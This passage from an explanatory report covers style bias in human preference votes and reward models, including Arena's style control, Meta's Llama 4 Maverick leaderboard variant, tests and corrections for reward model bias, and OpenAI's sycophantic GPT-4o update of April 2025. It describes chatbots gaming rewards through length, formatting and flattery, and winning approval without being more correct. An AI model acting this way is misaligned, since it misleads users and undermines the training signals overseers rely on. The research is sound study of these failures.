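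The fitted strengths are the style-controlled scores. Suppose a wordy chatbot beats a terse one in 55% of votes, which corresponds to a total of 0.20 inside the sigmoid. If its extra length contributes 0.24, the difference in strength is 0.20 − 0.24 = −0.04. The model then predicts that the wordy chatbot would win 49% of votes if the answers were equally long.

Style control changed the 2024 ranking substantially. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Arena still uses this regression and has added other corrections to it. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began counting votes from battles that interrupt an ordinary chat in May 2026. In those battles, voters favoured the response on the left, and a model had an advantage if another model from the same company had written the earlier replies, so Arena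 added a term to the regression for each bias.

### Converting a coefficient into votes

Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emojis and tone to Arena's regression in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025). A language model sorted the responses into five tones, from very negative to very positive.

| Feature | 2024 coefficient | 2025 coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 |
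| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Emojis | – | −0.004 |
| Very positive tone | – | 0.029 |
| Positive tone | – | 0.015 |
| Neutral tone | – | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | – | −0.043 |
| Very negative tone | – | −0.003 |

Length has by far the largest coefficient, and all the others are below 0.05 in size. The length coefficient barely changed between the two years, and LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* also describes the style coefficients as fairly stable in votes from April to July 2025.

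The effect implied by the 0.238 length coefficient depends on its unit, which is unclear because the 2024 post doesn't define "normalize". Normalizing usually means dividing by the standard deviation, which makes one unit a typical difference between two responses. If the post did this, an answer one unit longer than an equally strong one would win about 56% of votes (sigmoid(0.238)), and an answer two units longer would win about 62%. On the usual Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds, one unit of length would equal about 41 points.

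If the features were not rescaled, the same coefficient would imply a much smaller effect. An answer twice as long as its rival would win only 52% of votes, and no answer could win more than 56% through length alone. Anyone using the coefficient should check the scale in the code or refit the regression. Refitting is possible because LMArena published 140,000 conversations with their votes and counts of tokens and formatting.

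The coefficients also depend on which other features are in the regression. When LMSYS left out length, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain more lists. A developer who measured only lists would have overestimated how much voters cared about them.

Raw win rates also seem to overstate the effect of tone. Very positive responses beat neutral ones in 64% of battles, but the two tones' coefficients differ by only 0.054. That corresponds to about 51% of votes if a response scores 1 for the tone it has and 0 for the others. Most of the advantage presumably comes from other differences between the responses, such as their length and the chatbots that wrote them. Very negative responses also beat neutral ones slightly more often than not. Chen, Chiang and colleagues think this is because some users ask a chatbot to mock them and vote for the one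 that does it properly.

### The Llama 4 Maverick case

On 5 April 2025, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and announced an Arena score of 1417, second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Willison noticed in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that the announcement credited this score to an "experimental chat version", not to the model that people could download. Meta described the experimental version as "optimized for conversationality", according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025).

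The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the experimental version of Llama 4 dropped from second to fifth with style control on. Arena then published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, with the prompts, responses and votes. The model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons. Arena also added the released version, which ranked 32nd as of 12 April.

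Arena said that Meta hadn't interpreted Arena's policy as the site expected developers to, and that Meta should have stated clearly that it had customised this version for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena promised to change its rules to prevent such confusion. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". The Verge noted that Meta hadn't explicitly broken any rule.

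Style control moved the experimental version down only three places, so the four features it measures don't explain the whole gap between 2nd and 32nd. Part of the rest may be style that those features miss, such as humour or friendliness. Chen, Chiang and colleagues found that the experimental version fell when they controlled for tone and emojis as well. The emojis probably didn't help it much, since their coefficient is close to zero. The experimental version may also have given better answers, but outsiders couldn't test this because Meta never released it. The Decoder pointed out that many models' scores were nearly the same, so the ranks also exaggerate the gap.

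Meta could also choose from many candidates. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Arena before the release, and that Arena let a few favoured companies publish only their best result. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if style plays no part. If 27 variants were equally good and each score had a random error of about 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. That is half the effect of one unit of length. If the variants differ in style, picking the winner also selects whatever style voters like best, even if nobody knows what it is. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score and limit private variants, for example to three at a time.

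### What people say they want and what they reward

Arena has no record of what its voters value. For PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, participants first said how important they found qualities such as factuality, helpfulness and safety. They then wrote prompts, saw up to four chatbots answer each one, and rated every answer from 1 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed 29,347 of these answers, rated by 1,396 people.

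The researchers computed twelve features from the text of each response. Seven were rough measures of the qualities in the survey. For example, they counted warnings and caveats to estimate safety, and measured the response's similarity to the prompt to estimate helpfulness. The other five were not in the survey: length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, praise for the user, and wording used to refuse a request or remind the user that the chatbot is an AI.

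The regression compared responses to the same prompt and controlled for which chatbot wrote each one and where it appeared on the screen. The table lists some of the features and the change in rating for a one-standard-deviation increase in each.

| Feature | In the survey? | Change in rating (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.56 |
| Similarity to the prompt | Yes, as helpfulness | +3.69 |
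| Refusal or AI disclaimer | No | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | No | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Yes, as good writing | +1.58 |
| Warnings and caveats | Yes, as safety | +0.05 |

The chatbot and screen position alone explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings. Adding the seven measures of stated values raised this to 22.6%, while adding the five other features instead raised it to 23.1%. Adding all twelve raised it to 25.6%, leaving about three-quarters of the variation unexplained.

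This doesn't show that people care more about length than about accuracy, because length was measured exactly, while factuality was estimated from the number of figures and capitalised words per 100 words. The polished zelvamol reply could score well on that estimate while giving the wrong time. The two groups of features might compare very differently if each answer's accuracy were actually checked.

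Chen, Zheng and Zhu distinguish a response's measured features from the qualities readers perceive in it. After each conversation, participants rated how factual, helpful or safe their chosen response had seemed. They rated longer responses as more factual and informative, while the density of figures and capitalised words made almost no difference. Someone who wants accuracy can therefore end up rewarding length.

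Whether people reward what they say they value also depends on the distinction. Participants who said they valued a quality more than others did were, on average, no more influenced by the text measure of it when rating responses. But they did give higher ratings to chatbots that other participants perceived as strong on that quality. The size of this second result is uncertain because each chatbot's reputation averages many people's opinions, which makes it less noisy than a measure of a single response.

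Asking people why they chose an answer reveals little about the effect of length. The reasons participants gave closely matched the qualities they perceived but were only weakly related to measured features. A rater who writes "it was more informative" may be describing a real impression without knowing that length helped create it. This is another reason to be cautious about the HelpSteer2 explanations, most of which mentioned correctness.

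Participants' specific requests were more informative about their ratings. Those who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight. The weight on length averaged 0.23 across participants, with a standard deviation of 0.17. If these weights are normally distributed, about one participant in eleven prefers shorter answers.

### Finding features that nobody thought to measure

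Regression can only estimate the effect of features it is given. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find features automatically. The method turns each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one embedding from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to describe these differences using 32 features, of which about four are active for any pair.

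A language model reads the pairs in which a feature is strongest and describes the feature in a few words, such as "uses emojis". Another language model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the model's labels don't match the feature. Controlling for length, a regression then estimates how much each remaining feature changes an answer's chance of winning.

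The first steps don't use votes, so a developer can run them before paying raters to see what a model could learn from a set of pairs. In PRISM, the responses came from 21 chatbots and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four responses with deliberately different values, and these differed more in topic.

With the votes included, Movva and colleagues compared what raters rewarded in several datasets.

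| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

Some preferences conflict between datasets. For example, flippant jokes raised the win rate on Arena and Reddit but lowered it in HH-RLHF, a dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants. A developer who mixes these datasets trains the reward model on contradictory preferences about tone.

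The sustainability result shows how easy such a table is to misread. The responses tended to raise sustainability when the user hadn't asked about it, which may be why raters marked them down. Hostility to the environment is an unlikely explanation, because about three-quarters of the Community Alignment raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn to penalise the topic itself, even when a user asks about it.

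The figure for formatting looks far too large beside Arena's coefficients. By those coefficients, going from one unit fewer of headers, lists and bold text to one unit more should raise the win rate by about 3 points, compared with 19 here. The most likely reason is that Movva and colleagues didn't model each chatbot's strength separately. If better chatbots also use more formatting, the estimate for formatting includes some of the effect of their quality. The team also removed questions with objectively right answers, such as mathematics and code, so the results can't show how voters weigh style against correctness.

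The method helps find individual bad labels. Many of the refusals that lost on Arena were responses to toxic requests, and the winning response often contained unsafe material. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 clearest examples, the accuracy of a reward model trained on the data rose from 8.9% to 46.2% on a safety test where guessing gives 25%. Its accuracy on other tests stayed about the same.

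### Ratings that change when the same person answers again

All these estimates assume that a vote expresses a preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked in PRISM for pairs of ratings that one person had given to the same or nearly the same exchange. In 136 of the 683 pairs (20%), the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant said "Hello", received the same short greeting three times, and rated it 10, 50 and 100.

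Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 inconsistent cases with exactly identical text into four types:

- In 57%, they judged that the person had no real opinion to report, as with the greeting.
- In 32%, the person seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model can seem balanced one day and evasive the next.
- In 9%, the person had probably misread the task or not paid attention.
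- The last case looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

These percentages are shares of the inconsistent ratings, so they don't mean that 57% of all ratings are meaningless. Repeated greetings are also a poor guide to how people judge long answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that preferences are probably stable when one response is clearly better.

Purely random instability in votes makes style look less important than it is. Suppose 20% of Arena votes are coin tosses and a longer answer wins 56% overall. The other votes must favour it 57.5% of the time, which corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.30 instead of 0.24. Collecting more votes makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this bias.

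Inconsistent raters can also skew ratings in one direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, one person gave 100 to a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Less consistent raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Leaving out the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

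Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as evidence that inconsistency makes judgments more permissive, but there may be a simpler explanation. Strict raters who score nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent, so they would look more consistent even if their opinions were no firmer. The team also doesn't know whether dropping inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

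A developer can easily check whether votes are stable by showing raters some pairs a second time with the responses swapped. A rater who prefers the polished reply whichever side it is on has at least a stable preference, while one who always picks the reply on the left is judging neither style nor correctness.

### When longer answers are also better

The main objection to all these regressions is that nobody assigned the styles at random. A chatbot may write a longer answer because it has more correct information to give. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning problem, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. The regression would then attribute votes to length when the reasoning caused them.

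A correlation between length and useful content could account for the whole length coefficient. For example, voters might not care about length at all but like useful content, with a coefficient of 0.5 for each standard deviation. If length and useful content had a correlation of 0.5, a regression that included only length would give it a coefficient of about 0.24, almost exactly Arena's figure.

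If longer answers win votes because they contain more useful information, style control would remove real quality from the scores. Suppose one chatbot tells zelvamol users when to take the next tablet, and another also gives the limit of three tablets in 24 hours. The second chatbot's answers are longer because they include something users need. Controlling for length would discount some of the votes it won by mentioning the limit.

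The regression can also correct too little for style, because it counts the effects of tone, humour and confident wording as part of a chatbot's strength unless someone measures them. So a chatbot's true quality may lie outside the range between its ordinary score and its style-controlled score.

PRISM provides a slightly better comparison because, in later turns, participants rated two responses from the same chatbot, so differences in ability between chatbots couldn't explain the ratings. In those turns, an extra standard deviation of length was associated with 1.84 more points, compared with 5.56 in the first turn. The longer response might still have contained more useful information, and people may rate later turns differently for other reasons.

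When answers can be checked, a developer can add correctness to the regression. Its coefficient would show how many votes an answer gains by being right, compared with being longer. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the site began ranking models by factual accuracy as well as human preference in July 2026. Combining such checks with individual votes would help with factual questions, but it wouldn't measure other qualities, such as how clear an explanation is.

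### Rewriting the same content at random

A randomised experiment avoids the problem by making style independent of everything else. The developer rewrites a chatbot's answer in a different style, keeping the same claims. For example, the developer could add a heading and a sympathetic opening to the plain zelvamol reply. A checker who hasn't seen any votes confirms that both versions make the same claims. In each battle, a random draw decides which version the voter sees.

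Any systematic difference between the two win rates then comes from the rewrite. If the plain version wins 50% of its battles and the polished version wins 54%, polishing the answer adds 4 percentage points to its win rate against those opponents. Estimating that difference to within 2 points takes about 4,800 votes for each version. In 2024 LMSYS wrote that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting, but the 2025 sentiment study was still observational.

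Using the rewritten answers in ordinary battles is better than showing the two versions side by side. Voters who see the same advice twice can only choose by style, so even a slight preference for headings could decide most of their votes. In an ordinary battle, the answers also differ in content, as they do in the votes the developer wants to understand.

The developer can also randomise correctness by entering all four versions of the zelvamol reply (plain or polished, right or wrong) in ordinary battles, with and without the leaflet.

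Length is harder to randomise than formatting because most ways of lengthening an answer also add content. Repeating a point in other words keeps the claims the same, but it only tests whether voters like padding. To test whether they like detail, the developer has to add true, relevant facts to some versions and padding of equal length to others. If voters prefer only the versions with added facts, style control has been penalising chatbots for being informative.

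## Testing and correcting the reward model for style bias

Testing human voters with randomly rewritten answers takes thousands of votes. A reward model can score the same rewrites in minutes, so developers can test it much more thoroughly than they can test its raters. They need to, because a reward model can favor a style more strongly than its raters do.

### How a mild taste becomes a strong one

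Suppose 60% of raters prefer the longer of two otherwise equal answers. A reward model that fits them perfectly scores the longer answer about 0.41 higher, which corresponds to a 60% preference under the Bradley-Terry formula. But a developer who always picks the higher-scoring answer will get the longer one every time, not 60% of the time.

A reward model can also fit the raters' choices poorly. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three sets of comparisons. In the set from the WebGPT project, raters had preferred the longer answer only 55.7% of the time. Yet among answers to the same question, the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. The model gave the two answers in most training pairs nearly equal scores. When it scored them far apart, it usually favoured the longer answer, even if raters had preferred the shorter one.

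The team then used these reward models for RLHF on small Llama models and compared answers of similar length from before and after training. On the WebGPT questions, only 2% of the gain in reward remained, so nearly all of the gain came from writing longer answers. For general conversation 27% of the gain remained, and for technical questions 53%.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for being close to a target length. On the WebGPT questions, language models acting as raters preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. These judges may also like length, but that can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave even longer text and won only 48% of the time.

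### Changing one feature at a time

The basic way to test a reward model is to change one feature of a response and compare the two scores. Formatting is easy to test this way because the tester can just delete it. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) ran this test on 200 responses for each kind of formatting. An unbiased judge should choose the formatted version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the one with emojis 87% of the time. One Llama-based reward model chose bold text 95.5% of the time but emojis only 15%, so each model needs its own test.

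Very little data can create a style bias. When Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons without lists, it scored the version with a list higher 51% of the time. This rose to 77.5% when they added pairs in which the version with a list was marked as better, equal to 0.7% of the data.

Removing jargon or vagueness takes more than deleting words, so a language model has to rewrite the response, and it may also fix a typo or drop a detail. One remedy is to rewrite twice, first adding the feature and then removing it. The test then compares the two rewrites with each other, because both contain the rewriter's other changes.

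Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used this method to test four open reward models for five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority of these judges on 39.4% of pairs. The rate was about 13% for lists, which people chose about as often as the models did, but over 50% for jargon and vagueness. Three language models tested as judges chose the sycophantic version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

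Some of this disagreement comes from how the team measured it. If each rater has a 60% chance of preferring the longer answer, a majority of three will choose it about 65% of the time. A perfectly fitted reward model will choose it every time, so it will disagree with the majority on about 35% of pairs. But this effect can't explain disagreement rates above 50%, where the models usually chose the version that people rejected.

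In the training data, when only one response in a pair contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time. Those responses may have been better in other ways, but the models probably learned from these choices to reward the jargon itself.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that several biases persist in newer reward models. They tested four models at or near the top of RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench, and one older model. To test for length bias, they used school mathematics problems and compared a wrong answer with both a short right answer and a padded right one. The older model favoured padding. Several of the newer models penalised it, sometimes enough to score a concise wrong answer above a padded right one. Their developers had tried to remove the preference for length and apparently overcorrected.

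All five models tended to score a confident wrong answer above the same answer with a hedge. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the right answer reduced their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The sycophancy test used only questions that a model got right without help, and the user then suggested a wrong answer. The models favoured agreeing with the user in 24% to 63% of cases.

### Pitting correctness against style

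These tests show whether a style raises a reward model's scores, but not whether it raises them more than being right does. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) collected right and wrong responses to about 1,300 prompts and prepared each in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Comparing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The right response is more elaborate than the wrong one in the easy comparisons, matches its style in the normal ones, and is less elaborate in the hard ones.

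The reward model in the earlier zelvamol table gave 0.1 points for the right time and 1.2 for polish. It would score 100% on easy and normal comparisons and 0% on hard ones.

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the best overall average, but it did worse than chance on hard comparisons and scored only 28.4% on those in mathematics. SOLAR scored high on hard comparisons but did worse when the right answer was the elaborate one, so it seems to favour plain answers, which is also a style bias.

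In an example from Liu and colleagues, a reward model scored a long wrong answer above a short correct one. It gave 4.48 to a correct sentence stating that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence.

The hard comparisons don't isolate style completely. GPT-4o made the concise versions by summarising the detailed ones, and in the chat section this shortened correct answers from about 350 tokens to 40. A summary that short leaves out content as well as padding. Researchers still use the benchmark, for instance in *AdaJudge* (2026), but the scores above date from October 2024, and newer reward models may do better.

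### Why human votes and correctness come apart

In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues tested reward models separately on human votes and on correctness. The human-vote test used 16,038 votes from Arena, and the correctness test used 2,555 prompts with checkable answers and 32 responses to each. They also tested a rule that always picks the longer response. The table shows some of the results for models from 2024, with the votes limited to hard prompts.

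| Model | Agrees with the vote | Picks the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 61% |
| Longer response wins | 59.8% | 46% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 64% |

OffsetBias was among the best at picking correct answers, but a developer who looked only at votes might have rejected it because it agreed with voters slightly less often than the length rule did.

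Even a perfect checker of answers could predict votes less accurately than a rule that picks the longer response. Suppose the two responses are equally correct in 80% of comparisons, and voters choose the right one 75% of the time in the other 20%. The checker has to guess when the responses are equally correct, so it agrees with 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 75% = 55% of votes. Voters miss errors and have reasonable preferences about tone, and neither helps a model that measures only correctness.

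Frick and colleagues then used nine reward models to train copies of the same chatbot and collected 12,190 votes on the results. A reward model's agreement with human votes predicted these results better than its ability to identify correct answers did, which isn't surprising because the results were also measured by votes. When the team controlled the final scores for style, agreement with votes became slightly less predictive, while the predictive power of correctness didn't change. A reward model's score in its weakest category also predicted the results better than its average score did, possibly because training exploits any weakness.

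### Correcting scores for length

The simplest correction estimates the effect of length and subtracts it. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, applied this to the AlpacaEval leaderboard, where a language model compares each chatbot with a baseline. Like Arena's regression on human votes, theirs splits the result into parts:

P(chatbot beats baseline) = sigmoid(difference in quality + φ × tanh(difference in length / typical difference) + adjustment for the question)

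The coefficient φ measures the effect of length, and tanh makes each extra word have less effect as the difference in length grows. Setting the length term to zero is meant to give the win rate the chatbot would have if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

Before the correction, one version of GPT-4 won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed. After the correction, its win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The leaderboard's correlation with Arena's rankings rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

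The correction also created a new way to cheat. A developer could shorten a chatbot's answers to questions it handles badly, and the regression would then attribute the losses to length. Dubois and colleagues limited this by adding a mild penalty on large values of the length coefficient φ.

AlpacaEval corrects a chatbot's average score over 805 prompts for length. The same correction is riskier in a training reward, which has to rank individual answers. Suppose a developer subtracts 0.8 points from the reward for every 100 words. The first two rows below are the earlier zelvamol replies. The other two are replies to a user who asks how to take the tablets safely this week. Both of these are correct, but the longer one also warns about cold remedies that contain the same drug.

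| Reply | Words | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, right time | 30 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Polished, wrong time | 180 | 1.5 | 0.06 |
| Interval between tablets only | 10 | 0.5 | 0.42 |
| Interval, daily limit and warning | 110 | 1.2 | 0.32 |

The correction ranks the right time above the wrong one, but it also ranks the reply without the warning above the more useful one. No single rate gets both rankings right, because fixing the first takes more than about 0.73 points per 100 words and keeping the second correct takes less than 0.70. The correction deducts points at the same rate for a timetable for the wrong dose as for a warning the user needs.

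### Changing the data or the reward model

Singhal and colleagues tried balancing the data so that the longer response won half the comparisons. On the WebGPT comparisons this removed the link between score and length, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. Some of that loss is harmless, because longer responses also tended to win in the test comparisons. On technical questions accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, yet the chatbot trained with the balanced reward model wrote shorter answers, and simulated raters preferred them to those from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. Balancing seems to work when the reward model can learn something other than length from the data.

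Deleting the affected pairs can remove much of the data and make the reward model less accurate. Zhang and colleagues had to delete 57% of their data to get rid of bold text and lists, and accuracy on RewardBench's harder chat comparisons fell from 71.4% to 64.4%.

*ODIN* (2024) instead gives the reward model two outputs, called heads. Training pushes one head to follow the answer's length and the other to be uncorrelated with length. The developer then discards the length head and uses the other as the reward.

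Zhang and colleagues adapted this to bold text, training the two heads so that their sum fit the raters' choices. The reward model then chose the bold version 56% of the time instead of 89%, but its accuracy on ordinary chat comparisons fell from 98.3% to 84.2%. Bold text is so rare that many batches of training data contained none, which made the correlation unstable. When they grouped the pairs that contained bold text and skipped the correlation penalty for the others, accuracy rose to 98.0% and the reward model chose the bold version 54.5% of the time.

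Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models on counterfactual pairs. They took comparisons in which neither response had a given feature, then used GPT-4o to add it to the losing response. They kept the original winner as the preferred response, so the new pairs linked the feature with losing. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their RewardBench scores hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length.

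But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had favoured lists about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers less often, so there was no excess preference to remove. In every new pair, the response with the feature is the rejected one, which trains the model to penalise the feature rather than ignore it. Adding some pairs in which a good response has the feature and is preferred might prevent this.

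### Removing a direction inside the model

Fein and colleagues' correction needs no retraining. Before a reward model gives a score, it turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and a final layer converts that list into the score. The correction changes the hidden state:

1. Collect pairs of responses that differ in the unwanted feature, such as a short right answer and a padded version of it.
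2. Average the hidden states of the padded answers, average those of the short ones, and subtract the second average from the first. Scaled to length 1, the result is a direction p that represents padding.
3. For each new response with hidden state h, calculate p · h, which measures how far h points in that direction.
4. Replace h with h − α(p · h)p and let the final layer score the result. With α at 1, this removes the direction completely.

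Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers and p is (0.6, 0.8). A padded answer has the state (2, 1), and the short version has (1.4, 0.2). If the final layer adds the first number to half the second, their scores are 2.5 and 1.5. The padded answer's p · h is 2, so step 4 subtracts (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The short answer's p · h is 1, so step 4 subtracts (0.6, 0.8) and leaves the same state, which means both answers now score 0.5.

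Removing the length direction narrowed the gap in reward between padded and short answers, whether a model had favoured padding or penalised it. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method also reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models and the effect of answer-option order in three.

Fully removing the confidence directions can also remove useful information. The team labelled right and wrong answers with low, medium or high confidence and checked whether the reward models favoured high confidence when the answer was right. Full removal raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. The second model did better with partial removal (α = 0.5).

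The correction did not work well on sycophancy. Agreeing with a user is good when the user is right, but the models seem to represent agreement with right and wrong suggestions in much the same direction. Removing that direction reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, but it also reduced agreement with right ones or had some other drawback. The correction also did not work well on a weak tendency to score text by how closely it resembled the writing of particular language models. Fein and colleagues think this tendency is too entangled with content for a single direction to capture.

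### Checking that the bias hasn't moved

A correction can succeed on the measure used to test it and still fail when the reward model is used to choose between answers. Some of the same researchers re-tested an earlier length correction in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026). Across all prompts, it cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But choosing the best answer means comparing answers to the same prompt. In those comparisons, the four newer reward models tended to score shorter answers higher after the correction, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before.

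Removing one bias can strengthen another. When Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty to the reward for a small Llama model, its answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but its accuracy on trivia fell from 56% to 41% and it expressed more confidence. Without the penalty, the same training changed neither accuracy nor confidence. Hedging takes extra words, so the penalty probably discouraged it.

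The team proved that no test on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias or overcorrects, because the outcome also depends on which chatbot the developer trains. They recommend using the corrected reward to train at least two chatbots, or to select among their answers, and then checking the resulting answers for length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

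Fein and colleagues did part of this for their length correction by having each reward model pick the best of 64 answers. Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. On AlpacaEval, the length-controlled win rate rose for four of the five reward models and fell for the fifth. They did not measure whether the chosen answers had become more confident.

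## Detecting models that win approval without doing better

A chatbot usually gets better ratings after training on a preference reward. Its answers may have improved, or it may have learned wording that wins approval regardless of content. The reward goes up in both cases, so a developer needs a second measurement to tell them apart.

### How training turns a slight preference into a habit

Suppose 56% of raters prefer a reply that flatters the user to an equally correct one that doesn't, so the flattering reply scores 0.24 higher. How often the trained chatbot flatters then depends on β, the weight on the drift penalty.

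Training maximises the reward minus that penalty. At the maximum, every reply must have the same score after the penalty, because otherwise the model could gain by shifting probability from a lower-scoring reply to a higher-scoring one. Setting the two penalised scores equal and rearranging gives

odds of flattery now = odds of flattery at the start × e^(difference in score / β)

If the starting model flatters in 20% of its replies, the odds are 1 to 4, and the formula gives these results:

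| β | Replies that flatter after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 24% |
| 0.2 | 46% |
| 0.1 | 74% |
| 0.05 | 97% |

The raters have the same mild preference in every row, and the reward model makes no errors. Real training usually stops before the maximum, so the table shows what training moves toward.

Training strengthens a preference for right answers in the same way as a preference for flattery. But a model can flatter on any question, while it can learn to give the right answer only if it sometimes finds it. On questions where it can do no better than guess, it can improve only the presentation.

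### Tracking approval and correctness together

The basic test is to measure approval and correctness at several points in training. Approval is the share of answers that people judge to be right, and correctness is the share that are right. The difference is the approval-accuracy gap. If approval climbs much faster than correctness, the model is probably getting better at seeming right.

A small gap can still hide a lot of bad judgments, because

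approval = correctness × (share of right answers approved) + (1 − correctness) × (share of wrong answers approved)

If half the answers are right, and people approve 60% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, approval is 50% and the gap is zero, even though people have misjudged 40% of the answers. A developer should therefore also track the false positive rate, which is the last share in the formula.

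Correctness has to be measured independently of the people whose approval is in question. The zelvamol replies could be checked against the leaflet, but asking more raters who don't have the leaflet would not show whether the replies are correct.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI launched its sycophantic update to GPT-4o after favourable user tests, but without a separate test for sycophancy. Its second account of the update, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

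The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an added reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A modest change in weights can greatly change how often a model flatters. Suppose flattery lowers the primary reward by 0.3 and raises the thumbs reward by 0.5. If the thumbs reward has 30% of the weight, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.06, but at 45% it raises the total by 0.06. With β at 0.05 and a model that starts out flattering in 20% of its replies, the formula above gives a flattery rate of 7% in the first case and 45% in the second.

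Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual offline tests, which looked good, and gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI gave the testers' concerns less weight than the positive results and launched the model.

The user tests were a poor check on the new reward because they measured much the same thing. OpenAI uses such tests to measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model that has learned to collect thumbs-up will do well on them. The expert testers provided the only independent measurement, but they produced no figure to compare with the other results.

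The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI published its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, within days. It blamed too much focus on short-term feedback for responses that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, a change in the same direction as the hindsight feedback that Liang and colleagues tested. It also promised to let users choose between several personalities.

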